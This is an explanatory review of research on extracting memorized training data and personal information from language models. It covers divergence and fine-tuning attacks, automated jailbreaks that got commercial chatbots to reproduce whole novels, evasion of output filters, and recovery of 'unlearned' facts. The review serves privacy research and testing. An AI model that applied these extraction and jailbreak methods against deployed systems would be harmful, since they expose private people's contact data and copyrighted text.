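Nasr and colleagues started with a standard untargeted test. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and measured how much of the output belonged to a passage of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from the web. The share ranged from 0.09% to 1.44% for nine open models without chat training, and was 0.02% of 50 million tokens for GPT-3.5.

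Nasr and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 had memorized a lot of text and that its chat training was keeping this text out of its replies. This would explain why it appeared to have memorized much less than the open models. GPT-3.5 Instruct, a sibling model from OpenAI that follows instructions but isn't built for conversation, had a share of memorized text of at least 0.85%, about 40 times that of GPT-3.5. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the two models were similar in size.

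Refusals explain only part of that effect. A chatbot that receives a fragment of Wikipedia usually replies to it instead of continuing the text. Attacks that rely on continuation therefore work poorly on chatbots even when the model doesn't refuse.

Nasr and colleagues confirmed matches without seeing the chatbots' training data by merging four public training collections into nine terabytes of web text and searching it for every 50-token passage the models produced. The search misses near copies and anything outside the four collections, so their counts are lower bounds.

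The first attack, a divergence attack, makes a chatbot abandon its task and produce unrelated text. Most of this text is nonsense, but some of it is training data. For about $200, Nasr and colleagues recovered 27,171 different passages from GPT-3.5. The attack made the model produce training text about 150 times as often as ordinary prompts did. The longest passage was more than 4,000 characters long and came from a website's terms of service.

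The same attack didn't work on GPT-4, and spending $113 on Gemini 1.5 Pro yielded text from only 23 documents. The attack also nearly failed on open models that readily produce training text under ordinary prompts, so a model that resists it may still have memorized a lot.

The second attack uses fine-tuning, a service OpenAI sells that trains a finished model a little further on new examples. After fine-tuning on 1,000 passages of text, the models stopped responding like chatbots and went back to continuing whatever text they were given. This cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. Nasr and colleagues then generated about 1,000 outputs from each model and counted those that contained training text. They ignored any match that also appeared in the fine-tuning passages, so the models must have learned the remaining matches before fine-tuning.

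| Outputs containing training text | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on public documents | Fine-tuned on passages from the first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 10.23% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97% | 11.49% | 20.46% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0% | 0.4% | 3.71% |

Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, is the clearest example of how a test can mislead. A tester who found no training text in 1,000 outputs could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 0.3%. That would be fair for ordinary prompts but would badly understate what the weights contain, since the base version produced training text in 9.64% of its outputs. A fine-tuning attack raised the chat version's rate to less than half of the base version's, so the attack probably missed some memorized text too.

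A fine-tuned model can also complete a chosen document. When Nasr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the beginnings of passages it was known to have memorized, it produced the next 50 tokens exactly for more than 75% of them. For excerpts from published books, which may or may not have been in the training data, the figure was 4%. Being able to choose the document makes a big difference to privacy, because an attacker can look for a particular person's data. Someone who wants Ilse Tamworth's address could run the divergence attack for weeks and get only unrelated text, but they could give a fine-tuned model the opening of the choir's page and try to get the rest.

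The amount of training text that an attack recovers is evidently a poor guide to how much personal data it exposes. An automated tool flagged phone numbers or email addresses in 1,455 of 15,309 outputs (9.5%) from the divergence attack, though it checks only format, so the count includes any that the model invented. The fine-tuning attack produced training text at a much higher rate, but a far smaller share of its outputs contained phone numbers or email addresses, with only three from GPT-3.5 and two from GPT-4.

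OpenAI has since blocked the divergence attack that worked on GPT-3.5. Nasr and colleagues expected the fine-tuning attack to be harder to stop without major changes to the service. Post-training data is also at risk. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), an untargeted attack recovered examples of it, many of them word for word or nearly so. A company that uses customer conversations to teach a model how to behave could therefore expose those conversations.

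### Whole novels from four commercial models

*Extracting books from production language models* describes a test of four newer systems in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Their developers have since released newer models. The researchers tried to recover 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States. They chose most of them because an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorized them heavily.

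The researchers gave each model a few words from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If the continuation was roughly right, they kept asking for more, without supplying any more of the book's text. When a model refused at the start, they used a jailbreak, an attack that gets around refusals. The jailbreak was automated and made up to 10,000 attempts per book.

The researchers measured success by near-verbatim recall, the share of the book that the model reproduced in long, almost exact passages. They counted only passages with at least 100 matching words, while the standard test requires 50 tokens, or about 38 words. As a control, they used a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

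The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* varied enormously.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

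Gemini and Grok complied with the first request, without a jailbreak. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers jailbroke them. Claude then reproduced nearly all of four books, including George Orwell's *1984*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and no model got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel by Courtney Milan.

*Extracting books from production language models* warns against using these figures to rank the models, because each comes from a single run and the researchers used different settings for each model. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is an especially poor measure of what it had memorized, because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more of its memorized text when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried the requests it refused. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request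 and later agreed to an identical one.

Gemini's reproduction of three quarters of a novel is compatible with the drop in exact copying that Google reported for Gemini 2.5. Google's tests used a broad sample of training text, in which passages from any one novel are rare, while the book researchers tested the text that a model was most likely to have memorized.

In September 2025, the researchers told all four companies what they had found, then waited 90 days before publishing. After the 90 days, their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

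### From famous novels to one email address

These experiments show that a model can retain long stretches of text through post-training, and that commercial safeguards don't reliably stop people from extracting it. They don't measure how much personal data the models have memorized. A famous novel is unusually easy for a model to memorize because copies, excerpts and quotations appear all over the web. The choir put Tamworth's address on one page, so unless many directories have copied it, her address is probably more like *The Duchess War* than *Harry Potter*.

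Rare data isn't necessarily safe, though. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that appeared in only one training document each. (A single document can repeat the same string many times, which makes it easier to memorize.)

*Private Memorization Editing* (2025) reports extraction rates for some older base models, which have no refusals to overcome. When researchers prompted GPT-J with text from its training data, it gave the right email address 16% of the time on average and the right phone number 4% of the time. Longer prompts helped, with GPT-Neo 1.3B reproducing 96 email addresses from 50-token prompts and nearly twice as many from 200-token prompts. Some of these successes may be guesses, as in Luo and colleagues' tests.

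Guessing is much less of a problem with books, since Claude is very unlikely to have produced 6,658 words of *Harry Potter* by guessing. But a model can still make things up after an attack overcomes its refusal. When GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote about the right characters and events in its own words, and its near-verbatim recall was zero. The researchers could check the output against the book, but a stalker who gets a phone number from a jailbroken chatbot may be unable to tell whether it is real.

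In *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage*, Nakka, Jiang and colleagues (2025) overrode refusals in three open models, and at least 80% of the replies then stated a private attribute of a public figure. Only some of these replies contained true information, and a model could often guess the attribute. The number of answers is therefore a weak measure of memorization, whether the model is jailbroken or asked directly.

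Refusals also depend on the kind of data requested. Grok 3 will continue a novel but might still refuse to give out a stranger's phone number, because xAI may have trained it to treat the two requests differently. To measure how well a chatbot protects phone numbers, an evaluator has to run the attack on phone numbers.

### Blocking copied text at the output

A developer can also put a filter between the model and the user. Like a refusal, a filter leaves the memorized text in the weights, but it can still block that text when the model does not refuse.

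GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters or more of public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, got memorized code past this filter by asking for it in a slightly different style. Sometimes Copilot changed the capitalization or spacing without being asked, or made a small mistake, and the filter let the code through.

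GitHub hadn't disclosed exactly how its filter worked, so Ippolito and colleagues built one that blocked every exact copy of a sequence on its list. In their main experiments, the list held the ten-token sequences that appear at least ten times in the Pile. Before the model added each token, the filter checked whether that token would complete a sequence on the list. If so, the model had to choose a different token.

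The tests used GPT-Neo models with up to 6 billion parameters. Output that would otherwise have closely copied the training text became much less similar to it. But in some cases the model changed only about one token in ten, so a reader would still recognize the text as copied. It might misspell a word, alter the punctuation or write "&" instead of "and". Many of the copies that survived were lists of numbers.

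This kind of filter works badly for personal data, even when the model copies it exactly. Suppose Tamworth's address is eight tokens long and appears on one page. The filter blocks only ten-token sequences that occur ten times, so it would miss the address. Even a filter that blocked every ten-token sequence in the training data would miss a reply such as "The treasurer's address is heronlake52@example.org", because the words around the address differ from those on the choir's page. Blocking shorter sequences would catch the address but also many ordinary phrases. A developer could instead block anything that looks like an email address, but then the chatbot couldn't give anyone the local library's email address.

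*SCOPE* (2025) still describes this type of filter as effective against verbatim repeats but vulnerable to paraphrases and minor edits. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites Ippolito and colleagues' experiments as a warning that a defence can score well on surface-level measures without protecting privacy.

In early trials of the more recent book experiments, Google's commercial service stopped returning Gemini's text after a number of requests, citing its rules on reciting copyrighted material. The researchers avoided most of these interruptions by changing their settings. The filter detected the extraction, which Gemini's refusals did not, but the researchers still recovered most of the novel.

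### What refusals still do

Refusals still have some value, because most people who want a stranger's phone number will ask a chatbot once or twice and give up if it declines.

The *Harry Potter* jailbreak for GPT-4.1 succeeded on attempt 5,179, which gives a rough idea of how much persistence matters. If each attempt had a 1 in 5,179 chance of success, someone typing ten variations by hand would succeed about 0.2% of the time, while someone running 10,000 automatically would succeed about 85% of the time. One run is very weak evidence for that chance, and the attempts may not be independent, but the gap would be large on any reasonable estimate. The company could also notice thousands of similar requests from one account and intervene.

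Money is less of an obstacle. The $200 attack on GPT-3.5 cost less than a cent per passage, and fine-tuning the model cost $3. Whether an attack is worth even that much depends on the attacker's alternatives. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that security researchers should report costs because they help determine whether an attack is practical. Cooper uses the example of a disputed study of how fine-tuning revives the recall of novels, and asks why anyone would spend hundreds of dollars on scattered fragments of a book that they could buy whole for much less.

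The same argument applies to Tamworth's address for as long as the choir publishes it, since anyone can look at the page. If someone starts harassing her and the choir takes the page down, the chatbot may be the easiest remaining place to find the address. The harasser would have a strong reason to keep trying, and might get past a refusal that stops nearly everyone else.

The protection refusals give also depends on who controls the model. A company that runs its own chatbot can limit the number of requests, restrict fine-tuning and block an attack after learning of it, as OpenAI did. A developer that releases the weights gives up these options, because anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it in private or directly calculate the probability it assigns to an address. A high refusal rate for such a model shows only what people will see if they use it as released.

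Even an email address that nobody can extract from an unmodified chatbot today may become easier to extract after the developer trains it further. Zhang and Mireshghallah found that further training on harmless facts made models reproduce more memorized email addresses, although the models still refused requests much as before.

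## Can memorized data resurface after further training?

Developers may train a model further after testing it, to improve its reasoning or adapt it to a customer's work. Zhang and Mireshghallah examined whether this later training can make a model reveal personal data it memorized much earlier. They started with three models that could already follow instructions and decline some requests: Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters), Qwen3.5-397B (397 billion) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion).

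### Trivia questions and Enron addresses

Zhang and Mireshghallah trained the models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model answers questions and a program scores the answers. Developers use this method mostly to improve mathematical and logical reasoning, but here the models trained on 1,052 short factual questions about obscure subjects. The answers came from Wikipedia, and none was an email address.

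A reply earned a reward of 1 if it contained the right answer, 0.1 if it didn't, and 0 if it was empty. The model wrote a group of replies to each question, and the training procedure made each reply more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

If only one of eight replies is right, it has an advantage of about 2.6, and each wrong reply has an advantage of about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore mainly strengthens right answers that the model already gives sometimes. A memorized email address that rarely appears in the output is similar to these answers, but no reward in this experiment depended on an email address.

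Before and after this training, Zhang and Mireshghallah asked each model for the email addresses of 200 people in the Enron emails. They had removed every address that followed one of six common patterns based on the owner's name, such as firstname.surname. Recall is the share of the 200 addresses that the model gave correctly within ten tries.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-397B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
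| Recall before | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.155 |
| Recall after | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0.370 |
| Refusal rate before | 86.33% | 12.88% | 8.78% |
| Refusal rate after | 81.20% | 7.30% | 8.78% |
| Real addresses listed when given no name, before | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Real addresses listed when given no name, after | 16 | 65 | 83 |

DeepSeek recalled 31 addresses before the further training and 74 after it. As a control, the researchers made up addresses for 100 fictional employees, and the models never produced any of them. When DeepSeek was prompted to list any Enron addresses, without being given names, about 82% of its answers were real both before and after the training, so it hadn't simply become more likely to generate false ones.

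The control is less strict than it looks because some of the real addresses may have been easier to guess than the made-up ones. Each made-up address combined a fragment of a name with a two-digit number, which is very hard to guess, while the filter left in real addresses with patterns such as the surname alone or a nickname. A fairer comparison would have used real addresses of the same kinds that the models had never seen. Still, training on trivia is unlikely to make a model much better at guessing Enron's address formats, so most of the increase is probably recall.

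It is also debatable how unrelated the training was. Zhang and Mireshghallah describe the questions as free of personal data, but their example asks for a named person's birthday. That birthday is public, but it is still information about an identifiable person, and answering the question means recalling a detail about someone from their name, just as a request for an email address does. Training on mathematics might have a smaller effect, or none.

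### Would ordinary release tests miss the change?

Zhang and Mireshghallah conclude that the tests ordinarily used to decide whether to release a model would not reveal the change. The DeepSeek result partly supports this conclusion, since the model's refusal rate stayed the same while its number of correct addresses more than doubled. Refusals fell slightly in the other two models, but not by enough to explain the rise in recall. Qwen3-8B answered 13.67% of requests before the training and 18.80% after it, an increase of about two fifths, while its correct addresses rose from one to ten.

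However, a behavioural privacy test would have flagged both DeepSeek and Qwen3.5 before the extra training. DeepSeek already answered about nine in ten requests for a named employee's address, a refusal rate of 8.78%, and Qwen3.5 answered almost as many. Only Qwen3-8B resembles a model that might pass, and it ended up giving ten addresses out of 200. The experiment did not include the most worrying case, a large model that refuses nearly every request and keeps refusing while its memorized addresses become easier to extract.

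The check on general ability used only 60 multiple-choice questions on geography, world history and biology, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Qwen3-8B scored between 78% and 89% at different points in the training. A moderate loss of ability could go unnoticed, so the check can't establish that the training changed only recall.

Zhang and Mireshghallah also reported the point in training at which each model's recall was highest. A developer would choose when to stop training for other reasons, and might release a model that leaks less. They tested only English email addresses from one company, whose messages circulate widely online, and they acknowledge that other personal data might behave differently. Ilse Tamworth's address, which appears on only one web page, may be memorized too weakly to resurface this way.

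A developer would therefore see a rise like DeepSeek's by counting correct addresses, but could miss it by checking only refusals and general ability. Google and other developers might also detect it if they repeated the extraction attacks they already run after the last stage of training.

### Fine-tuning on addresses and novels

Earlier researchers had used fine-tuning to recover personal data. In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 models on Enron emails, then on Wikipedia articles until the models could give hardly any of the addresses. They then fine-tuned each model on 30 of the original name and address pairs and asked it for the rest. The largest model's success rate rose from 0.11% to 35.19%.

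Much of that rise was probably guessing, since a model can learn Enron's usual address format from 30 examples. On addresses outside enron.com, the same model improved only from 0.19% to 3.71%, and some of those addresses may also have been guessable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the Enron format may have inflated the main result.

After fine-tuning on ten pairs, GPT-3.5 produced 699 of 1,000 Enron addresses, but no separate figure was reported for other domains. Llama 2 produced none after 100 examples. Meta had tried to remove sites full of personal information from its training data, so the model may never have seen the emails. Even so, its score of zero is hard to explain, because 100 examples should have taught it the usual address format and let it guess some correctly. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether GPT-3.5 was recalling addresses or guessing them.

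Books are much harder to guess. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 only on novels by Haruki Murakami, training them to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of passages from other authors' books. The models reproduced 48.5% of each book on average, counting every run of at least five matching words across 100 attempts per passage. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7.4% by this measure, and no run was longer than 26 words.

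Five words is a low threshold for a match, even though the researchers ignored phrases that were already in the summary. More than three quarters of the matching text was in runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6% was in runs of 50 or more, or about 3% of an average book. A few books came back in much longer passages. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's children's novel *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words. This is the study that Cooper criticized for its cost, and most of the books did yield only scattered fragments.

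Liu and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning text and tested the resulting models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Novels by Virginia Woolf worked about as well as Murakami's, but machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues infer that fine-tuning revives memorized books when it uses text that the model saw in pre-training. But machine-written stories also differ from published novels in style, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

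Their most useful result for testers comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released both a base and an instruction-tuned version. The base model reproduced up to 92% of a book by the five-word measure. The instruction-tuned version reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5% of the books, but between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami. Testing only the instruction-tuned version would have badly underestimated what its weights still held.

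### When a model forgets and then remembers

Further training can also reduce memorization. Wei and colleagues found that memorization rose while the inserted passages were appearing in training, peaked after the last of them, and then declined. But a model can still contain information that it no longer recalls.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) shows with invented biographies that memorized data can resurface. A model learned one set of facts and then trained only on new ones. Its recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as the same training continued, and then declined more slowly. The new data contained none of the old facts, so any facts the model recalled after the collapse must have survived it. According to the study, training on new facts shifts the model's internal representations of all the old ones together, which hides them without erasing them.

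Token probabilities can reveal facts that a model no longer gives in its answers. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model learned facts one after another from repeated statements. When the model could no longer answer any question about a fact, the statement of that fact still kept about 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. For example, if training had raised a statement's probability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred, keeping 69% of the gain in log-probability would leave it at about one in 130,000. The statement would rarely appear in ordinary output, but it would still be nearly eight million times as likely as before training.

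Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, looked for the same behaviour in email addresses. They inserted Enron addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and trained GPT-2 XL on it. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model at that point) after every tenth of the training and ran an untargeted attack with 25,000 prompts on each one.

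Some addresses appeared in the output of one checkpoint, disappeared from the next and later came back. Others, which the model was trained on only once, didn't appear at the checkpoint that followed but did at a later one. Borkar and colleagues call this second pattern assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorization they found.

Memorized data seems to resurface when later training text contains similar names. The researchers took 177 addresses that had surfaced late, removed the later training text that overlapped with the owners' names, and repeated that part of the training. Only ten of the addresses still appeared. The same thing would happen if the model had been guessing from similar addresses, so some of the 177 may not be true recall. Tamworth's address doesn't contain her name, so the model would be less likely to produce it by guessing.

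Borkar and colleagues also found that adding some people's addresses to the training data could make other people's up to 7.5 times as extractable. Removing addresses and retraining the model also made other addresses extractable. A developer who deletes Tamworth's page and retrains the model therefore needs to test other people's addresses as well as hers.

### Recovering data after unlearning

Retraining a large model for every deletion request would be extremely expensive. Researchers have proposed cheaper unlearning methods, which adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), based on a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, warns that information that looks forgotten may still be recoverable.

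Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They then tried four methods of making the model unlearn the 40 questions about two of those authors. Three scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of how closely a model resembles one that never saw the deleted data. The fourth, RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations of the unwanted text, scored 0.765.

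Gupta and colleagues attacked the unlearned models by having another language model rewrite each question in eight styles, such as role play and appeals to authority, and revise the attempts that failed. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the right answer it revealed.

attack success rate = replies scoring above 0.2 ÷ all replies

The 84.3% success rate for RMU is the share of replies (270 of 320), not the share of forgotten facts that the attack recovered, because each of the 40 questions counts eight times. The rates for the other methods were between 72.8% and 75.3%. The model's rate before any unlearning was 87.5%, so by this measure RMU had almost no effect.

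Gupta and colleagues report no attack on a model that never saw the two authors, so an important baseline is missing. Such a model would make up answers, and the judge sometimes counted made-up answers as leaks. For example, it gave a score of 0.739 when the attacked model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, though the right answer was a florist and a game developer. A person who checked ten replies without seeing the scores found that the judge was right about seven. The judge had counted two wrong answers as leaks and missed one real leak.

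Some right answers were also easy to guess. Gupta and colleagues' main example is an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, whom the model correctly placed in Kuwait City. Others could only have been learned in training, such as a 27-word sentence one model reproduced about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. The study shows that these methods left some facts recoverable, but not how many.

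*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) introduced the attack that Gupta and colleagues adapted. Rybak and colleagues tested it on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after unlearning 20 of the invented authors (400 questions), and used a different judge from Gupta and colleagues. They counted a fact as leaked if any of up to 4,220 prompts revealed it.

| Unlearning method | 3-billion model: replies counted as leaks under attack | 1-billion model: facts leaked to plain questions | 1-billion model: facts leaked under attack |
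|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 84.3% | 0.25% | 16.5% |
| AltPO | 75.3% | 1.5% | 30.0% |
| SimNPO | 74.7% | 2.0% | 60.0% |
| NPO | 72.8% | 4.75% | 36.25% |

RMU did worst of these four methods in one study and best in the other. The studies used different models, amounts of deleted data, judges and definitions of success, so neither ranking reliably shows which method protects data best. Both studies found that an attack can reveal more than the standard tests suggest. But in Rybak and colleagues' attack, the program that writes the prompts is also given the right answer, so it could include hints that a stranger looking for Tamworth's address couldn't supply.

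Attackers who can retrain a model can also try to recover deleted facts by fine-tuning it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the deleted facts, then tested them on others that nobody could infer from the first group. The models regained at least 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of fine-tuning. Feng, Xu and colleagues object in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some recovery tests teach the model the missing information again. Deeb and Roger's design largely answers this objection, because the fine-tuning text neither contained nor implied the tested facts.

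Feng and colleagues also found that results vary greatly from task to task, and later work supports this finding. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), one model regained 28 percentage points of accuracy on the deleted material when the researchers retrained it after RMU. Three unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B regained at most about one point. Unlearning had damaged those three versions so badly that they no longer worked properly, so their small gains aren't evidence of clean deletion.

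People with access to a model's weights can recover hidden knowledge without retraining the model. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested 23 unlearned models on multiple-choice questions about hacking. Some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons (small computing units) brought back some of the suppressed answers.

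Ranking the right answer above three others is much easier than producing an email address without any options to choose from, so these results don't show that an attacker could extract a deleted address from 14 of the 23 models. But they are reason enough for a developer not to tell Tamworth that her address is gone merely because the model no longer gives it.

### What one checkpoint reveals about the next

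Tests of one checkpoint are a better guide to what a later checkpoint has memorized than to what it hasn't. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether checkpoints from partway through the training of the Pythia models could be used to predict what the finished models would memorize. Most of the sequences that an early checkpoint had memorized were also memorized at the end. But the finished model had also memorized many sequences that early checkpoints had not, and only checkpoints from late in training had memorized most of the sequences that the finished model did. Some of the sequences absent from early checkpoints must have become extractable long after the model was first trained on them.

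Later training can decrease or increase how much memorized text a model reproduces. Instruction training made Llama 3.1 405B reproduce far less of its memorized books, and fine-tuning on Murakami reversed most of that. Borkar and colleagues therefore recommend that privacy audits cover all the data a model has trained on, not only the data from the latest stage. A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless product manuals would need to test for personal data from pre-training. It has probably never seen that data and may be unable to get it from the original developer.

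A developer with a list of known addresses can repeat the test with little compute. The Enron experiment used 200 names, five prompt wordings and ten tries per wording, or about 10,000 short replies per checkpoint. With access to the weights, the developer can also compare the probability of each address with those of matched controls to detect memorized addresses that don't yet appear in the output. Zhang and Mireshghallah didn't measure these probabilities, so it is unclear whether the probabilities would have predicted which addresses the model produced after further training.

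Memorized data can also resurface without further training. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, can bring back information that unlearning had suppressed. People routinely quantize open models to run them on cheaper hardware, so a developer who tests only the original weights can't rule out that a quantized copy will give Tamworth's address.

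## When does ordinary use leak data that attacks miss?

Most people who get a stranger's phone number from a chatbot were not attacking it. They may have asked for a pharmacy's number or for help with a letter. Extraction attacks can miss these leaks because ordinary prompts produce different text than attack prompts do, or because the chatbot found the data outside its weights.

### Copying without an attack

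In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech compare what base models copy under attack with what they copy otherwise. They tested three models whose training data is public: Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed English text; DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further, mainly on Danish; and OLMo 3 32B. They searched the whole training collection for every output, so each match they report is training text.

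Each model generated 10,000 continuations, of up to 256 tokens each, in five settings. The prompt was empty, one common word such as "The", an everyday sentence, a sentence resembling the training data, or the first 50 tokens of a random training document, as in a prefix attack. The table gives the share of outputs containing at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text.

| Model and collection searched | No prompt | One word | Everyday sentence | Similar sentence | Prefix attack |
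|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, English | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, English | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Danish | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| OLMo 3 32B, English | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

A prefix attack on randomly chosen documents doesn't set an upper limit on what a model will copy when it isn't under attack. Three of the four rows show more copying with no prompt than under attack, and OLMo 3 copied more than four times as often. Sentences, however, produced far fewer long copies than the attack did.

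Most of the unprompted copies were harmless. Barmina and colleagues inspected the 100 OLMo 3 outputs with the longest matches and found that 72 were coding exercises or code. Comma produced many software licences, and DFM Decoder produced notices of sales and auctions from 18th- and 19th-century Danish newspapers. Such text recurs constantly in the training data with small variations, so a model without a prompt readily produces it.

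Repetition and code don't explain all of this copying. Without a prompt, 6.6% of Comma's outputs contained a long passage whose first 50 tokens occur only once in the training data, compared with 5.1% under attack. When the researchers excluded outputs that looked like code, OLMo 3 still copied slightly more often with no prompt (8.7%) than under attack (6.3%). A page like the choir's, which exists in one copy, could therefore appear in unprompted output. The study didn't count personal data, so it is unclear how often this happens with names and addresses.

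The attack also produced a lot of training text that a standard scoring method would not count. Only 1.0% to 2.2% of its outputs continued the chosen document correctly for the next 50 tokens, while 9.0% to 13.6% contained a long copy of some training text. Barmina and colleagues conclude that most of these copies came from other documents. A tester who prompts a model with the choir's page and checks only for Ilse Tamworth's address would not notice if the model gave the address of another choir's treasurer.

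### A score for propensity

To compare the two conditions, Barmina and colleagues define a propensity score:

propensity score = rate without an attack ÷ (rate without an attack + rate under attack)

The score is 0 if the model never copies without an attack, 0.5 if it copies equally often either way, and 1 if it copies only without one. For OLMo 3 and sentences resembling its training data, the score is

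1.7 ÷ (1.7 + 9.0) ≈ 0.16

With no prompt, it is 41.4 ÷ (41.4 + 9.0), or about 0.82. Excluding code reduces the second score to 0.58.

The score doesn't measure how much the model copies. It is about 0.09 both for a model that copies in 0.1% of ordinary outputs and 1% of attacks and for one that copies in 5% and 50%, though the second copies 50 times as often in ordinary use. The score is also unstable when both rates are tiny, because a handful of extra matches can change it a lot. The researchers therefore recommend publishing both rates with the score, and they warn that a low score doesn't show that a particular document is safe.

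A low rate of copying can matter when many people use a model. If 0.8% of outputs contain a long copy of training text, about 8,000 in a million will contain one, and the people who receive them won't have been looking for training text.

These figures don't describe chatbots. All three models are base models, and post-training could raise or lower the rates. The tests also used empty prompts, which chatbot users don't send, and sentences that were not real requests. To keep the ordinary settings distinct from an attack, the researchers removed every sentence that occurs in the training data. This excluded 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences for OLMo 3, although real users often type such sentences. Users also name people, books and organizations without quoting any text about them, and the study leaves such prompts to future work.

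### What chatbots copy in real conversations

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots 3,696 harmless writing tasks, such as a travel blog post about Rwanda. They tested versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini. They compared the responses with ten terabytes of web text and counted every exact match of at least 50 characters (eight or nine words), excluding text already in the prompt.

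Such matches made up between 7% and 15% of the chatbots' text. Rates were similar in about 73,000 conversations between real people and somewhat older models. All of these models are out of date, but the study is still useful because it covers requests that people actually make.

Many stock phrases are long enough to produce a 50-character match. To check for this, Aerni and colleagues asked each model to write news articles about real events from before and after its training cutoff. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so nearly half of the overlap for those events probably reflects memorized news coverage, while the rest would have appeared anyway. People doing the same kinds of writing copied less. The median human story or explanation contained no match, although some human film reviews were plagiarized almost entirely.

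Longer copies were much rarer. About 2.5% of the chatbots' outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Barmina and colleagues counted copies of 50 tokens, which is usually 150 to 200 characters, so fewer than 2.5% of these outputs can have contained a copy that long. This roughly agrees with the 0.4% to 2.8% they found for sentences, despite the different models and search methods.

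Explanatory writing produced three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, and requests for encyclopedia entries produced the most, at over 27%. Asking the models to be creative reduced the average overlap but didn't prevent occasional very long copies. An evaluator who tests only story writing will therefore underestimate copying by a chatbot whose users mostly want facts.

Neither study would reliably detect a leaked email address, since heronlake52@example.org is only 23 characters long.

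### Reciting a page and answering a question

An address can also be easier to extract by asking for it than by prompting the model with a prefix, or the reverse. *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* (NeurIPS 2025) tested this by fine-tuning models on invented biographies that included personal data, training them to follow instructions, and then trying several ways of extracting the details.

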